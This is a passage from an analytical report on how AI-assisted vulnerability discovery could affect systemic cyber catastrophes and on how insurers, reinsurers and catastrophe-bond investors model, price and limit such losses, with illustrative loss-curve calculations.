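| Log4Shell | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| MOVEit | Thousands of firms | No | No | No |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes, as an automatic update | Yes | Days for most |
| PHP2Shell so far | Yes | No | Rarely | No |

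None of these incidents fully met all four conditions. WannaCry came close, but a kill switch stopped it. CrowdStrike's update reached far more machines than NotPetya did, but the company knew the cause within hours, the repair was simple, and 97% of the affected machines were working again within a week. If each machine had needed rebuilding, as at Maersk, the outage would have lasted much longer and cost far more.

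When an attack spreads automatically, defenders have little time to respond. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by David Moore and colleagues, found that the number of servers infected by Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected server would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. In practice, Slammer took about ten minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable servers because its own traffic congested the network. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but security teams that had not yet installed it could not have done so in ten minutes.

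Estimates of how far such an attack could reach are mostly guesswork. TechIntelPro's *CyberCube and Munich Re 2025 Systemic Cyber Risks Report Summary* (2025) describes a survey of 93 security professionals, who thought a severe outbreak could infect 25% of the world's systems and fully compromise 15%. They had no event of that size to judge from. The widest outage on record, caused by a CrowdStrike update, crashed less than 1% of all Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, so the survey's scenario is at least 25 times as large.

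Recovery also takes longer when many firms need help at once. Suppose the 500 victims in the opening example share incident responders who can handle 50 firms at a time and spend two weeks on each. The last 50 firms would wait 18 weeks, and the average wait would be nine weeks. In an ordinary year, with 5 or 10 victims, nobody would wait. Each victim's loss therefore grows with the number of victims, and treating the two as independent understates losses in the worst years. Sygnia was already turning victims away in October 2026, when no catastrophe was under way.

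### Which of these conditions AI changes

AI discovery most directly affects reach, because it finds more flaws in widely used software. Defenders find many of these flaws first, as they did with PHP, but after each disclosure attackers race to exploit the flaw before companies patch it, and they need to succeed at only some companies.

AI could also erode the protection that PHP users got from running many different versions. Suppose vulnerable servers come in 100 configurations, and each needs its own version of an exploit. A team that spends two weeks on each could cover 26 in a year. If AI cut that to a day, the team could cover all 100 in a little over three months, or sooner with several AI agents working in parallel. According to Hinton, the security training company OffSec claims that researchers at Wiz used AI to do in a week the exploit work that once took a top team months. The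 head of the security firm Trail of Bits says his company has an unreleased PHP2Shell exploit that works against standard configurations, so variety may already protect users less than Henriques suggests.

AI agents may change how attacks spread. NotPetya had only a few built-in ways to spread, so a network with no unpatched machine and no useful password in memory could stop it. An AI agent can look for another way in. GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 to solve the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. At that price, attacking 1,000 such networks would cost about $168,000, and an attacker could run the attacks at the same time. The median time of 15 hours is slow compared with Slammer's spread, but attackers would not need a flaw that every victim shares if agents can find a different one in each network. The shared cause would then be the AI tool, and patching any one product would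 not end the attack.

Automated vulnerability discovery gives people who already want to destroy things more ways to do so and lowers the skill they need, but it does little to change intent. It may shorten recovery slightly if defenders use the same tools to find out how an intruder got in, but a factory still has to rebuild its machines and catch up on its orders.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the other conditions limit the effect of faster discovery. Suppose attackers get a usable exploit for four widely shared flaws a year. Each has a 5% chance of becoming a self-spreading attack, a self-spreading attack has a 10% chance of being destructive, and a destructive one has a 50% chance of causing slow recovery. The product is one catastrophe per 100 years. If AI triples the number of flaws attackers can exploit, the rate becomes three per 100 years. If it also doubles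 the chance of automatic spread, the rate becomes six. The chances are not independent, since someone who wants to cause destruction will deliberately build an attack that spreads, so the true rate could be well above the product.

### Why profit-seeking criminals may hold back

Mass destruction pays badly. The table compares what criminals earned from three of the incidents.

| Attack | Victims | Criminals' income | Income per victim |
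|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Over 200,000 machines | About $140,000 | Under $1 |
| MOVEit | About 2,770 organisations | $75–100 million | About $27,000–36,000 |
| Change Healthcare | One company | $22 million | $22 million |

The MOVEit figure is an estimate by Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists. WannaCry's operators, whom the US government identified as North Korean, infected far more machines than they could handle and had no reliable way to match payments to victims. Word soon spread that paying did not restore files. CL0P chose its victims by the software they used, stole only data, and negotiated with those worth the effort.

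Fear of the police also restrains criminals. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, DarkSide said publicly that its goal was "to make money, and not creating problems for society". Self-spreading malware is especially risky for criminals because they can't control where it goes. Many Russian-speaking gangs design their software to skip computers with Russian settings, so as not to anger the authorities at home. One mistake in a self-spreading attack could undo that precaution.

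Ransomware crews also have little need for new methods. *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, as saying that the present system is "still sadly working quite well for them". They still get into plenty of companies through unpatched remote-access systems and logins bought from other criminals.

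Profit-seeking criminals who get hold of a shared flaw are more likely to steal data, as in the MOVEit attacks, than to shut down operations, as NotPetya did. That would still hurt thousands of firms in the same week, but most would face stolen data and legal fees rather than weeks of lost production. An insurer with many small policies could find this harder to absorb than one very large loss, because policy limits do not cap the number of claims.

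Governments also have reason to hold back because a self-spreading attack could hurt their own economies, as when NotPetya damaged Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. They might accept that risk in a war. Carelessness is harder to deter. The automated ransomware operation that Sysdig documented destroyed its victim's records, although it was apparently built to make money. If an attacker let a similar agent spread from one company to the next, it could cause a disaster the attacker didn't intend.

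## How insurers model many claims from one event

Insurers can estimate next year's ordinary claims from those of past years. They have no such record for an event that hits thousands of their customers at once, because cyber insurers have yet to pay for a true catastrophe. They rely instead on accumulation models, which simulate thousands of possible years and add up the claims in each. The leading models come from CyberCube, Moody's and Guidewire, whose model is called Cyence. According to Insurtech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6*, 75% of the 40 largest cyber insurers in the US and Europe use CyberCube's software. A mistake in it could therefore leave many of them short of capital at the same time.

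### From a list of policies to an exceedance curve

The model starts with each insured customer's revenue, industry, country and coverage. The modeller then maps the technology those customers share, such as cloud providers and operating systems. Internet scans reveal some of it and questionnaires reveal more, but neither would reliably show old PHP code behind a firewall.

The modeller next builds a catalogue of events and estimates how often each one happens, what share of the exposed customers it hits, how long it stops them working and what that costs. The model then applies the policy terms. A deductible leaves the first part of a loss with the customer, a waiting period excludes losses from the first hours of an interruption, and a limit caps the payout.

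This small catalogue is for an invented insurer with 10,000 policies and $100 million in yearly premiums.

| Event | Yearly chance | Customers exposed | Share hit | Payout per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | 5% | 3,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $30 million |
| Mass data theft | 4% | 1,000 | 30% | $200,000 | $60 million |
| Moderate malware outbreak | 1% | 8,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $200 million |
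| Severe malware outbreak | 0.25% | 8,000 | 15% | $500,000 | $600 million |

The computer simulates 10,000 years, with each event given its annual probability. The severe outbreak occurs in about 25 of those years and the moderate one in about 100. Ranking the years from largest loss to smallest gives the exceedance curve. The 1-in-200 loss is the loss in the 50th-worst year, which here is $200 million. That is twice the insurer's premiums, although these events cost an average of only $7.4 million a year.

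Real catalogues are much larger. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), a study of the US market by a reinsurance broker and a modelling firm, used 23 scenarios. The five costliest classes of event made up about 75% of the average annual loss. The most expensive scenario cost $23.8 billion, about nine times the study's assumed $2.6 billion in premiums. Carrier Management (2019) reports that business interruption accounted for 94.4% of the insured cost in a scenario where a leading operating system lost its users' data, and 92% in a long outage at a major cloud provider. The estimated losses therefore depend mostly on the assumed length of the stoppage.

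Insurers know some of the inputs to these models well. The contract sets the limit and the deductible, and ordinary claims show roughly what a day of downtime costs a company of a given size. But insurers rely mostly on expert judgement to estimate how often a catastrophe would happen and what share of customers it would hit.

That judgement can determine how much capital an insurer holds. Suppose a second expert puts the yearly chance of the severe outbreak at 0.6% instead of 0.25%. About 60 simulated years now contain it, so the 50th-worst year, which gives the 1-in-200 loss, costs $600 million, three times as much as before. Past experience can't show which expert is right, because the chance of 30 years without such an outbreak is 93% on the first estimate and 83% on the second.

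### Fixed scenarios

With a fixed scenario, an insurer works out what it would owe after one detailed event, without estimating how often such events happen. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. They estimated that the attack would cost the US economy $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and that insurers would pay $21 billion to $71 billion of that.

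Supervisors use the same method. Currat and colleagues describe a 2022 test by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which gave insurers three scenarios: a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a systemic ransomware attack. About 7% of the gross losses fell under policies that neither included nor excluded cyber attacks, which the industry calls "silent cyber". An accumulation model built only on cyber policies would have missed these losses. Afterwards the regulator urged insurers to reach a common view of how likely such events were. Each insurer could estimate its losses in a scenario, but it also needs the scenario's probability to decide how much capital to hold.

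Another kind of scenario starts from a real event and changes one detail, such as how long the disruption lasted. This works well for AI risks because an insurer can estimate what it would owe if NotPetya had used a zero-day, without first knowing how often that would happen. A UK House of Commons committee has called for financial authorities to run a joint stress test on AI.

### How far the models disagree

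In a 2023 comparison, Guy Carpenter ran the whole industry's policies through the three leading models. Carrier Management reports that estimates of the 1-in-200 loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, and estimates of the 1-in-50 loss from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer versions of the models.

| Model | 1-in-50 loss | 1-in-200 loss |
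|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest 1-in-200 estimate rose by 37% between the two studies and the lowest by 29%, although no catastrophe had occurred. Premiums grew by about 19% over the same period. Guy Carpenter attributes the rest of the increase to larger companies buying more cover with lower deductibles, and to vendors' changes to their models.

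The models differ more on the less extreme loss. The highest estimate is 3.7 times the lowest for the 1-in-50 loss but 2.3 times for the 1-in-200 loss. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023) described the same pattern in the earlier study as odd, since experience should be a better guide to events that happen more often.

More experience won't settle the argument soon. An event costing about $25 billion is a 1-in-50-year event in CyberCube's model and rarer than 1 in 200 in the other two. Each year without such an event slightly favours the lower frequency, but it would take about 150 such years to shift the odds between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 tenfold in favour of 1 in 200.

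Guy Carpenter traces the gap mainly to the share of companies that each vendor expects an event to hit, and partly to how often each expects events to occur. In a separate analysis, it found that the policyholder's revenue explained more of the disagreement between models than its industry or country did, especially for extreme losses. Missing data add to the spread. Coalition cites tests of five models by Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, in which withholding details such as the insured companies' names or industries lowered some results by up to 55% and raised others by up to 35%.

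In all the models, ransomware and other malware cause the largest losses, ahead of cloud outages and data theft. In CyberCube's and Cyence's models, spreading policies around the world also brings almost no benefit. The separate 1-in-200 losses for North America, Europe, Asia-Pacific and everywhere else add up to only 2.6% more than the global 1-in-200 loss in CyberCube's model and 0.3% more in Cyence's, compared with 15% more in Moody's. If the regions' catastrophes were unrelated, the global figure would be well below the sum. CyberCube and Cyence evidently expect the worst events to hit every region at once, as a flaw in a widely used operating system would.

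All three leave out some events in which a few companies suffer very large losses. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, by staff at AXIS, Gallagher, Moody's and Munich Re, calls these the "missing link" of catastrophe models. Its examples include the 2024 thefts from customers of the data company Snowflake, among them AT&T and Ticketmaster, and the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. The victims may share an obscure program, an industry or a political cause, and there are too many combinations to list in a catalogue.

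This gap matters more as exploits get cheaper, because niche software becomes worth attacking. If attackers hit 40 car dealers that use the same program and each have a $10 million policy limit, one insurer could owe $400 million for an event missing from its model. The group thinks large, diverse insurers would notice such events mainly in moderately bad years, while a specialist insurer could lose far more.

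### Where AI discovery enters the calculation

AI that finds flaws faster could raise three of the model's inputs: how often events happen, what share of customers each one hits, and how strongly events are linked.

If every event became four times as frequent and nothing else changed, today's 1-in-200 loss would become the 1-in-50 loss. Based on the published curves, the 1-in-50 loss would rise by 83% in CyberCube's model, 160% in Cyence's and 198% in Moody's. If frequency only doubled, the increases would be roughly 35%, 61% and 73%, assuming each curve follows a power law between the 1-in-50 and 1-in-200 losses.

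If payouts per claim stayed the same, doubling the share of customers hit would double every loss on the curve. An increase in this share, or reach, therefore raises the 1-in-50 loss more than an equal increase in frequency does in all three models. Reach depends largely on whether attackers get to systems before customers patch them. In the earlier example with a 10-day half-life, attackers who reached open systems ten times as fast broke into over 50% more systems, and claims would rise as a result.

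Links between events are harder to model. In the invented catalogue, a mass data theft and a moderate malware outbreak fall in the same year about once in 2,500 years if they are independent. Suppose instead that both can happen only in the one year in ten when criminals have just obtained a better AI model, and that each is ten times as likely in such a year. Each event is still as frequent over the long run, but the two now fall in the same year about once in 250 years. An insurer that bought protection against only one large event a year would have none for the second.

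CyberCube has said more in public about AI than its competitors. Its *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes a "High" frequency setting in the current version of the company's catastrophe model. The setting represents a period when attacks are easier to launch or attackers care less about causing visible disruption, and CyberCube thought in April that both might be true. As described, the setting raises the level of attack activity, but the user would still have to decide whether each attack reaches more companies.

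CyberCube published the odds that an insurer's loss ratio for a year, meaning claims as a share of premiums, will be higher than planned.

| Rise above the planned loss ratio | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% |
| 20 points | 10% |
| 30 points | low single digits |

These odds are close to those of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 15 points, on which a 60-point rise would almost never happen. They fit ordinary bad years better than catastrophes. Guy Carpenter (2025), working with Guidewire, estimated that in a 1-in-100 year for the US industry, a single event would add 105 points on top of 69 points of attritional losses. That event would cost $9.9 billion, two and a half to three times NotPetya's insured loss in 2025 terms.

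According to CyberCube, US loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, after the disclosure of a Windows flaw called BlueKeep and the spread of ransomware for hire. Insurers saw the full damage only when they published their accounts in early 2020. One such jump in a decade is consistent with CyberCube's estimate of a 3% chance each year, which implies about a 26% chance of at least one in ten years.

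The rise in attacks in October 2026 would test those odds if it continued. If an insurer expected a 50% loss ratio but received 60% more claims of the usual cost for a full year, its ratio would rise 30 points to 80%. If the increase lasted only three months, the ratio would be 57.5%. Claims may rise less than incident responders' caseloads, and the new claims may be smaller than usual. But CyberCube's odds exclude the effect of falling prices. If an insurer's rates fall 10%, a 50% loss ratio becomes 56% with no extra claims.

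### Whether AI breaks the models

Some insurers think AI will speed up attacks that their models already include. Sclafane (2026), in *Mythos Myths*, reports that Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, thinks the media has exaggerated the danger and that defenders have the advantage. Munich Re said in 2025 that the AI risks in its traditional cyber policies were manageable and that it saw no need for broad exclusions. Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, reports the insurer's warning that AI could raise claims and premiums by increasing the frequency of email compromise and payment fraud, which affect one company at a time.

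The evidence from the autumn mostly supports this view, since attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster. The vendors also already simulate malware that spreads through a zero-day. If AI only makes such events more likely, vendors can raise their frequency in the simulations, and insurers can charge more when policies renew, usually within a year.

Others doubt that changing a frequency is enough. In *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (2026), Richard Ford, a vice president at CyberCube, argues that underwriters now have to price a risk that keeps changing, because AI shifts the concern from the frequency of claims to their accumulation. Currat and colleagues argue more generally that cyber risk changes with technology, so a model that fits past losses can quickly become outdated even when the data are good.

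The catalogue also ties each event to a product or provider that the victims share. An AI agent that found a separate way into each network would not need a shared product or provider, so insurers could not use the map of shared technology to tell which customers were exposed.

Some AI losses would involve no attack. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a CyberCube report containing a grid of six families of AI events and eleven types of insurance policy, from property to directors' liability. CyberCube left all 66 squares blank for each insurer to mark as covered, excluded or unclear. Many insurers would find this hard. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read insurers' regulatory filings for the research institute RAND and found that most insurers neither cover nor exclude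 AI losses explicitly.

New data will be slow to help because insurers seldom record AI's part in a claim. Hinton notes that AI is therefore not among the top 20 causes in Allianz's claims data, although businesses rank it as their second-biggest risk. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, reports the broker's complaint that existing tests of AI models do not suit underwriting, so reinsurers charge extra for uncertainty instead of for a measured risk. A benchmark can show that a model solved a simulated network in 15 hours, but an underwriter needs to know how many customers' networks would be breached, and by whom.

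The models are also updated slowly. In Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026), Brittany Baker of CyberCube says the company's next catastrophe model is due in mid-2027. That is about 14 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it would double about three times in that period.

Both views are probably right about different parts of the loss curve. Insurers can see attritional claims arrive and change their prices, so a model that is a year out of date hurts their results for one year. They have no claims to learn from for the 1-in-200 loss, and model estimates of it already differed by a factor of two before AI could write difficult exploits.

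### What market prices imply

Insurers pass much of their cyber risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. A smaller part goes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into an account, earn interest on it plus an extra payment called the spread, and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster occurs. The expected loss is a modelling firm's estimate of the share of their money that investors will lose in an average year. The spread divided by the expected loss is the multiple, and a high multiple means investors want a much larger spread than the model alone would justify.

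Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* gives the figures for PoleStar Re, a series of bonds from the insurer Beazley.

| | Expected loss | Spread | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoleStar Re, 2024 bonds | 1.15% | 12.25% | 10.7 |
| PoleStar Re, late 2025 bond | 1.39% | 8.83% | 6.8 |
| All catastrophe bonds, late 2025 | | | 2.4 |

These prices may partly reflect investors' doubt about the model. If doubt were the only reason the multiples exceeded the ordinary 2.4, the 2025 spread would imply an expected loss of about 3.6% a year, 2.6 times the modelled figure. For the 2024 bonds, the implied loss would be 4.4 times the modelled figure. These ratios overstate the doubt because investors also charge for novelty, and bonds with a low expected loss tend to have higher multiples whatever the peril. Investors may also want to be paid for delay, because cyber claims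 develop slowly and their money can stay locked up long after an incident.

The fall in the multiple shows that investors had become more comfortable with cyber risk by December 2025, but that was four months before Mythos was announced, so it doesn't show what they think now. Baker told Artemis in September that no cyber bond of the main kind, which sponsors sell to large institutions, had come to market in 2026. The only new deal was a $35 million bond covering cloud outages. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attributes the shortage of new bonds to cheap reinsurance, which leaves insurers little reason to issue them.

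Some cyber reinsurance contracts pay when an insurer's total claims for a year pass a set amount, called the attachment point. Artemis' *Gallagher Re’s Cyber Aggregate XOL RAR index posts 32% decline* reports that prices for these contracts fell 32% in January 2026, after adjustment for expected changes in risk. *Gallagher Re cyber index shows 32% fall at 1/1* reports that too much capital was competing for the business, and that many insurers also obtained lower attachment points, so reinsurers start paying sooner.

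If a contract used to cost twice its expected losses, a 32% price cut brings the price to 1.36 times expected losses. Expected losses could previously double before the reinsurer lost money on average, but now they can rise by only 36%. A lasting 60% increase in claims would exceed that margin, and by even more for a contract that pays only above a threshold, because the reinsurer would bear most of the extra claims in a bad year.

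Prices for ordinary policies were still falling in the autumn. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts those rates with increasingly urgent warnings about Mythos from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Low prices might mean that insurers think the danger is small, but they might equally reflect surplus capital, which is S&P's explanation, and so carry little information about the risk of extreme losses. S&P expects rates to recover gradually, but thinks one or two years of losses followed by a sharp correction are plausible if insurers keep undercutting one another.

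Man Group, an investment manager, argues in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) that existing cyber bonds would withstand the disruption from advanced AI because most pay only for losses from a single occurrence and their attachment points are high. Suppose a bond pays only when one event costs an insurer more than $500 million. If AI causes 2,000 extra break-ins at $250,000 each, the insurer loses $500 million, but the bondholders lose nothing because each break-in is a separate event far below the threshold.

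That reasoning holds for a rise in separate attacks but not for a rise in attacks that each hit many companies. It also depends on what counts as one occurrence. If different groups used a PHP flaw against different companies for six months, an insurer would have an incentive to call the attacks one event, while its investors would argue that they were hundreds. Man Group's first reason also does not apply to Chubb's bond of late 2025, which covers total losses for the year instead of one occurrence. That should make it one of the cyber bonds most sensitive to an increase in frequency, yet Artemis found that it had one of the lowest multiples so far.

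### Why the insured tail is thinner than the economic one

Insurers' models describe insured losses. In Guy Carpenter's figures, the 1-in-200 loss is 1.8 to 3 times the 1-in-50 loss, depending on the model, which implies a tail index of 1.3 to 2.3. Past economic losses at individual companies suggest an index of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 for losses below $1 billion. The first index describes events and the second describes single victims, but policy limits must explain part of the difference.

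In a hypothetical event with 5,000 victims, only 1,000 have insurance, each with a $10 million limit. A public backstop pays 80% of insured losses above $4 billion.

| | Each victim loses $5 million | Each victim loses $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | $25 billion | $250 billion |
| Insured loss | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Insurers pay after the backstop | $4.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
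| Government pays | $0.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Victims pay | $20 billion | $240 billion |

When the damage grows tenfold, the insured loss doubles and the insurers' final bill rises by less than a quarter, so the victims bear nearly all the increase. Real insurance cover is also limited. Estimates of the uninsured share range from about 90%, a Geneva Association figure reported in *Cyber's great contradiction* (Insurance Business), to 99%, cited by Currat and colleagues.

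Exclusions can remove an event from the insured curve, though courts may not uphold them. After NotPetya, the drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that a Russian attack fell under their exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that the insurers had known about cyber attacks by governments for years without changing the wording, so Merck could reasonably take the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

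Insurers responded by changing their policy wording. Currat and colleagues report that property insurers, which bore most of the NotPetya claims, have since excluded many cyber losses. In 2019, Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covers cyber attacks. It later required cyber policies to exclude war and the most damaging state-backed attacks outside war. A repeat of NotPetya could therefore cause the same total losses but cost insurers much less.

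It is uncertain how much the new exclusions for state-backed attacks would reduce what insurers pay, because courts may not have tested them yet. The insurer would have to show who was behind the attack, and the US and British governments took eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. Criminals and spies who use the same AI tools may leave similar traces, which would make it even harder to identify the attacker. Some versions of the exclusion also keep cover for companies outside the country under attack.

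Chubb has offered a clause that gives customers 45 days to install a patch for a published flaw. After that, the customer bears a growing share of any loss from an attack through the flaw. Verizon found that the median time to fully fix flaws on CISA's list was 43 days, so nearly half of those repairs would miss the deadline. If AI lengthens the queue of patches, more companies will be late, and the clause will shift more of their losses from the insurer to them. Many policies also exclude failures of power grids and other infrastructure, or cover suppliers' outages only for named suppliers. However, competition is pushing insurers to widen their cover for suppliers' outages, and S&P finds that some are doing so, which makes them more exposed to one provider's failure.

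Governments could cover the extreme losses that insurers avoid. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that Swiss Re and the London School of Economics consider extreme cyber accumulation to be beyond private capacity by definition. They propose layers of public money, reinsurance and bonds. They also warn that AI's ability to find flaws might make attacks on critical infrastructure easier. Swiss Re would gain if taxpayers covered the most extreme losses, but observers without that interest have reached similar views. Currat and colleagues, for example, think public-private pools may be necessary for risks such as state-sponsored attacks.

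The US has a model for such a scheme in its 2002 terrorism insurance programme. Once an insurer has paid losses equal to 20% of its premiums in the relevant lines, the government pays 80% of the remaining insured loss, up to a yearly cap of $100 billion for the whole programme. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the programme includes cyber policies, but only if the government certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, and it had never certified any attack. In 2022 the Treasury asked for comments on a separate federal response to catastrophic cyber losses.

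A government backstop would leave the economic loss from a given attack mostly unchanged, but it could affect how many companies are vulnerable. Insurers often refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication or working backups. If a backstop made insurance cheaper and more companies adopted these protections to get it, fewer would be easy targets. But if insurers stopped checking for the protections because the government would pay for the worst events anyway, more companies would be vulnerable.

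## What happens to the loss curve when the parts move together

AI could change the number of incidents, their size and how many share a cause, all within the same few years. The effects of these changes do not simply add up. A tenfold rise in the number of incidents can leave the size of the 1-in-200 event unchanged, while a change that adds only five incidents a year on average can more than double it.

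### How the number of incidents affects the tail

Suppose a group of firms suffers an average of λ incidents a year, and each incident has a small chance p of costing more than some amount x. If the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds x in a year is 1 − e^(−λp), which is almost exactly λp when such losses are rare. With 100 incidents a year and p at 1 in 20,000, that chance is 0.5%, so a single loss above x is a 1-in-200-year event.

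The year's total, S, follows nearly the same rule when the sizes of losses are heavy-tailed. The worst years are then bad because of one enormous loss, so the total passes a high amount about as often as the largest single loss does:

P(S > x) ≈ λ × P(X > x)

*Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) states this as a general result for heavy-tailed losses. The formula is only an approximation at the loss sizes that matter in practice, and *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) gives figures to test it against. For 100 lognormal losses a year with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale, the 1-in-1,000 yearly total is 5,853 times the median loss. The formula gives about 5,063, which is 13% too low. Adding the average yearly total, 739, brings it to within 1%. If the standard deviation is halved, the formula is very inaccurate, because a bad year then consists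 of many moderately large losses.

For a Pareto distribution with minimum loss θ and tail index α, the loss with a yearly probability q is

x = θ × (λ/q)^(1/α)

Multiplying the number of incidents by k therefore multiplies the 1-in-200 loss by k^(1/α).

| Tail index | Twice as many incidents | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times the loss | 17.8 times |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
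| 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Extra incidents increase extreme losses more when the tail is heavy. At a tail index of 0.8, in the middle of the range estimated from past losses between $1 million and $1 billion, the 1-in-200 loss grows faster than the number of incidents. This holds only if the extra incidents have the same mix of sizes as the old ones and happen independently of one another, and AI could easily make either condition false.

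### Changing one part at a time

An illustrative group of firms has 100 incidents a year, with costs that follow a Pareto distribution starting at $100,000 with a tail index of 1.2. That index lies between the 0.7 to 0.9 estimated from individual companies' losses and the 1.3 to 2.3 implied by insurers' catastrophe models, and it gives a finite average. The median incident costs $178,000 and the average one $600,000. An average year costs $60 million, though about five years in six cost less than that. The largest incident of the year exceeds about $384 million in one year in 200, and the annual total exceeds about $430 million equally often.

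Each row below changes one thing. The 900 extra incidents in the third row cost $100,000 each on average.

| Case | Average yearly loss | 1-in-200 largest event |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $60 million | $384 million |
| Twice as many incidents of every size | $120 million | $684 million |
| 900 extra incidents, all under $1 million | $150 million | $384 million |
| Tail index falls from 1.2 to 1.0 | infinite | $2 billion |
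| New 1%-a-year event costing 500 firms $2 million each | $70 million | $1 billion |

The 900 small incidents represent the effect of cheaper attacks on small firms. They multiply the average yearly loss by 2.5 but leave the largest event unchanged. The firms still suffer about six losses above $1 million a year, but the share of incidents above that size falls from 6.3% to 0.63%, so an analyst who looked only at percentages would wrongly conclude that the tail had become thinner. The 1-in-200 annual total rises by roughly $90 million, the cost of the small incidents.

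A fall in the tail index does the opposite. The median incident rises only from $178,000 to $200,000, and incidents above $1 million go from about six a year to ten, but the 1-in-200 event becomes five times as large. Analysts would take a long time to detect the change. If they use the top 5% of losses to estimate the index, 100 incidents a year give them five usable losses. They would need about 29 years of records to bring the standard error down to 0.1, half the gap between 1.2 and 1.0. With ten times as many incidents, they would need about three years, provided the index did not change in that time.

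The shared event adds an average of five incidents and $10 million in losses a year. Five separate incidents a year at $2 million each would add the same $10 million but leave the 1-in-200 event at $384 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that for a fixed expected loss, more variable losses generally force insurers to hold much larger capital buffers. Here the shared event raises the average loss by a sixth, but it raises the capital needed to survive the 1-in-200 event 2.6-fold.

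### Several changes at once

If the number of incidents doubles and the tail index also falls to 1.0, the 1-in-200 event is $4 billion, over ten times the baseline. Multiplying the separate effects, 1.8 times and 5.2 times, would give only 9.3 times. The combined effect is larger because extra incidents raise the 1-in-200 loss more when the tail is heavier.

In other combinations, the effects overlap. If incidents double and the shared event also appears, the 1-in-200 event is still $1 billion, as it is with the shared event alone. Ordinary incidents would have to more than triple before they produced a $1 billion loss that often. The largest source of loss at a given point on the curve mostly determines that point, and growth in the smaller sources affects other points. If the shared event's yearly chance rises from 1% to 4%, the 1-in-200 event does not change, but the 1-in-50 event jumps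 from $215 million to $1 billion. Real shared events vary in size, so their curve would slope instead of rising in this sharp step, and a higher frequency would raise the 1-in-200 point too.

Incidents can also cause further incidents, as when a thief uses passwords stolen from one company to enter another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, uses a standard formula for such chains. If each incident causes η others on average, each original incident results in 1/(1 − η) incidents in total, counting itself. If attacks spread 50% more easily, raising η from 0.5 to 0.75, that total would double from two to four, and the incidents would arrive in clusters.

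### What defenders can change

Defensive uses of AI can be put through the same arithmetic.

| Defensive change | 1-in-200 event before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all ordinary incidents prevented | $384 million | $215 million |
| Every incident that begins with a software flaw prevented (31%) | $384 million | $282 million |
| Shared event half as likely | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Shared event reaches half as many firms | $1 billion | $500 million |
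| Firms spread over ten products, each with its own 1%-a-year event | $1 billion | $384 million |

Making the shared event less likely hardly reduces the 1-in-200 loss. Even cutting the event's chance by two-thirds would lower that loss only to about $960 million. Limiting the event's reach reduces the loss in direct proportion, which favours faster patching and divided networks over measures that only reduce the odds of an attack.

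In the last row, each of the ten products has 50 users among the firms. The average loss is still $70 million. Some shared event happens in about one year in ten, but each costs only $100 million, so the firms face more frequent losses that they can afford instead of one rare disaster.

That row assumes that attackers treat all products alike. But fixed costs draw them to popular ones, and Nagaraj and Lee reach the same result for fleets of AI agents built on one underlying model, so the most damaging events also become more likely. In their simulations of a shock common to the whole fleet, adding agents did not dilute the average loss per agent in the worst outcomes, which stayed near 1.3 units. Their numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them.

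### Which results survive a cap

The next table limits what any one firm can lose. A $1 billion cap stands for the value of a fairly large company, and a $10 million cap for an insurance policy limit.

| Case | No cap | $1 billion cap | $10 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $384 million | $384 million | $10 million |
| Twice as many incidents | $684 million | $684 million | $10 million |
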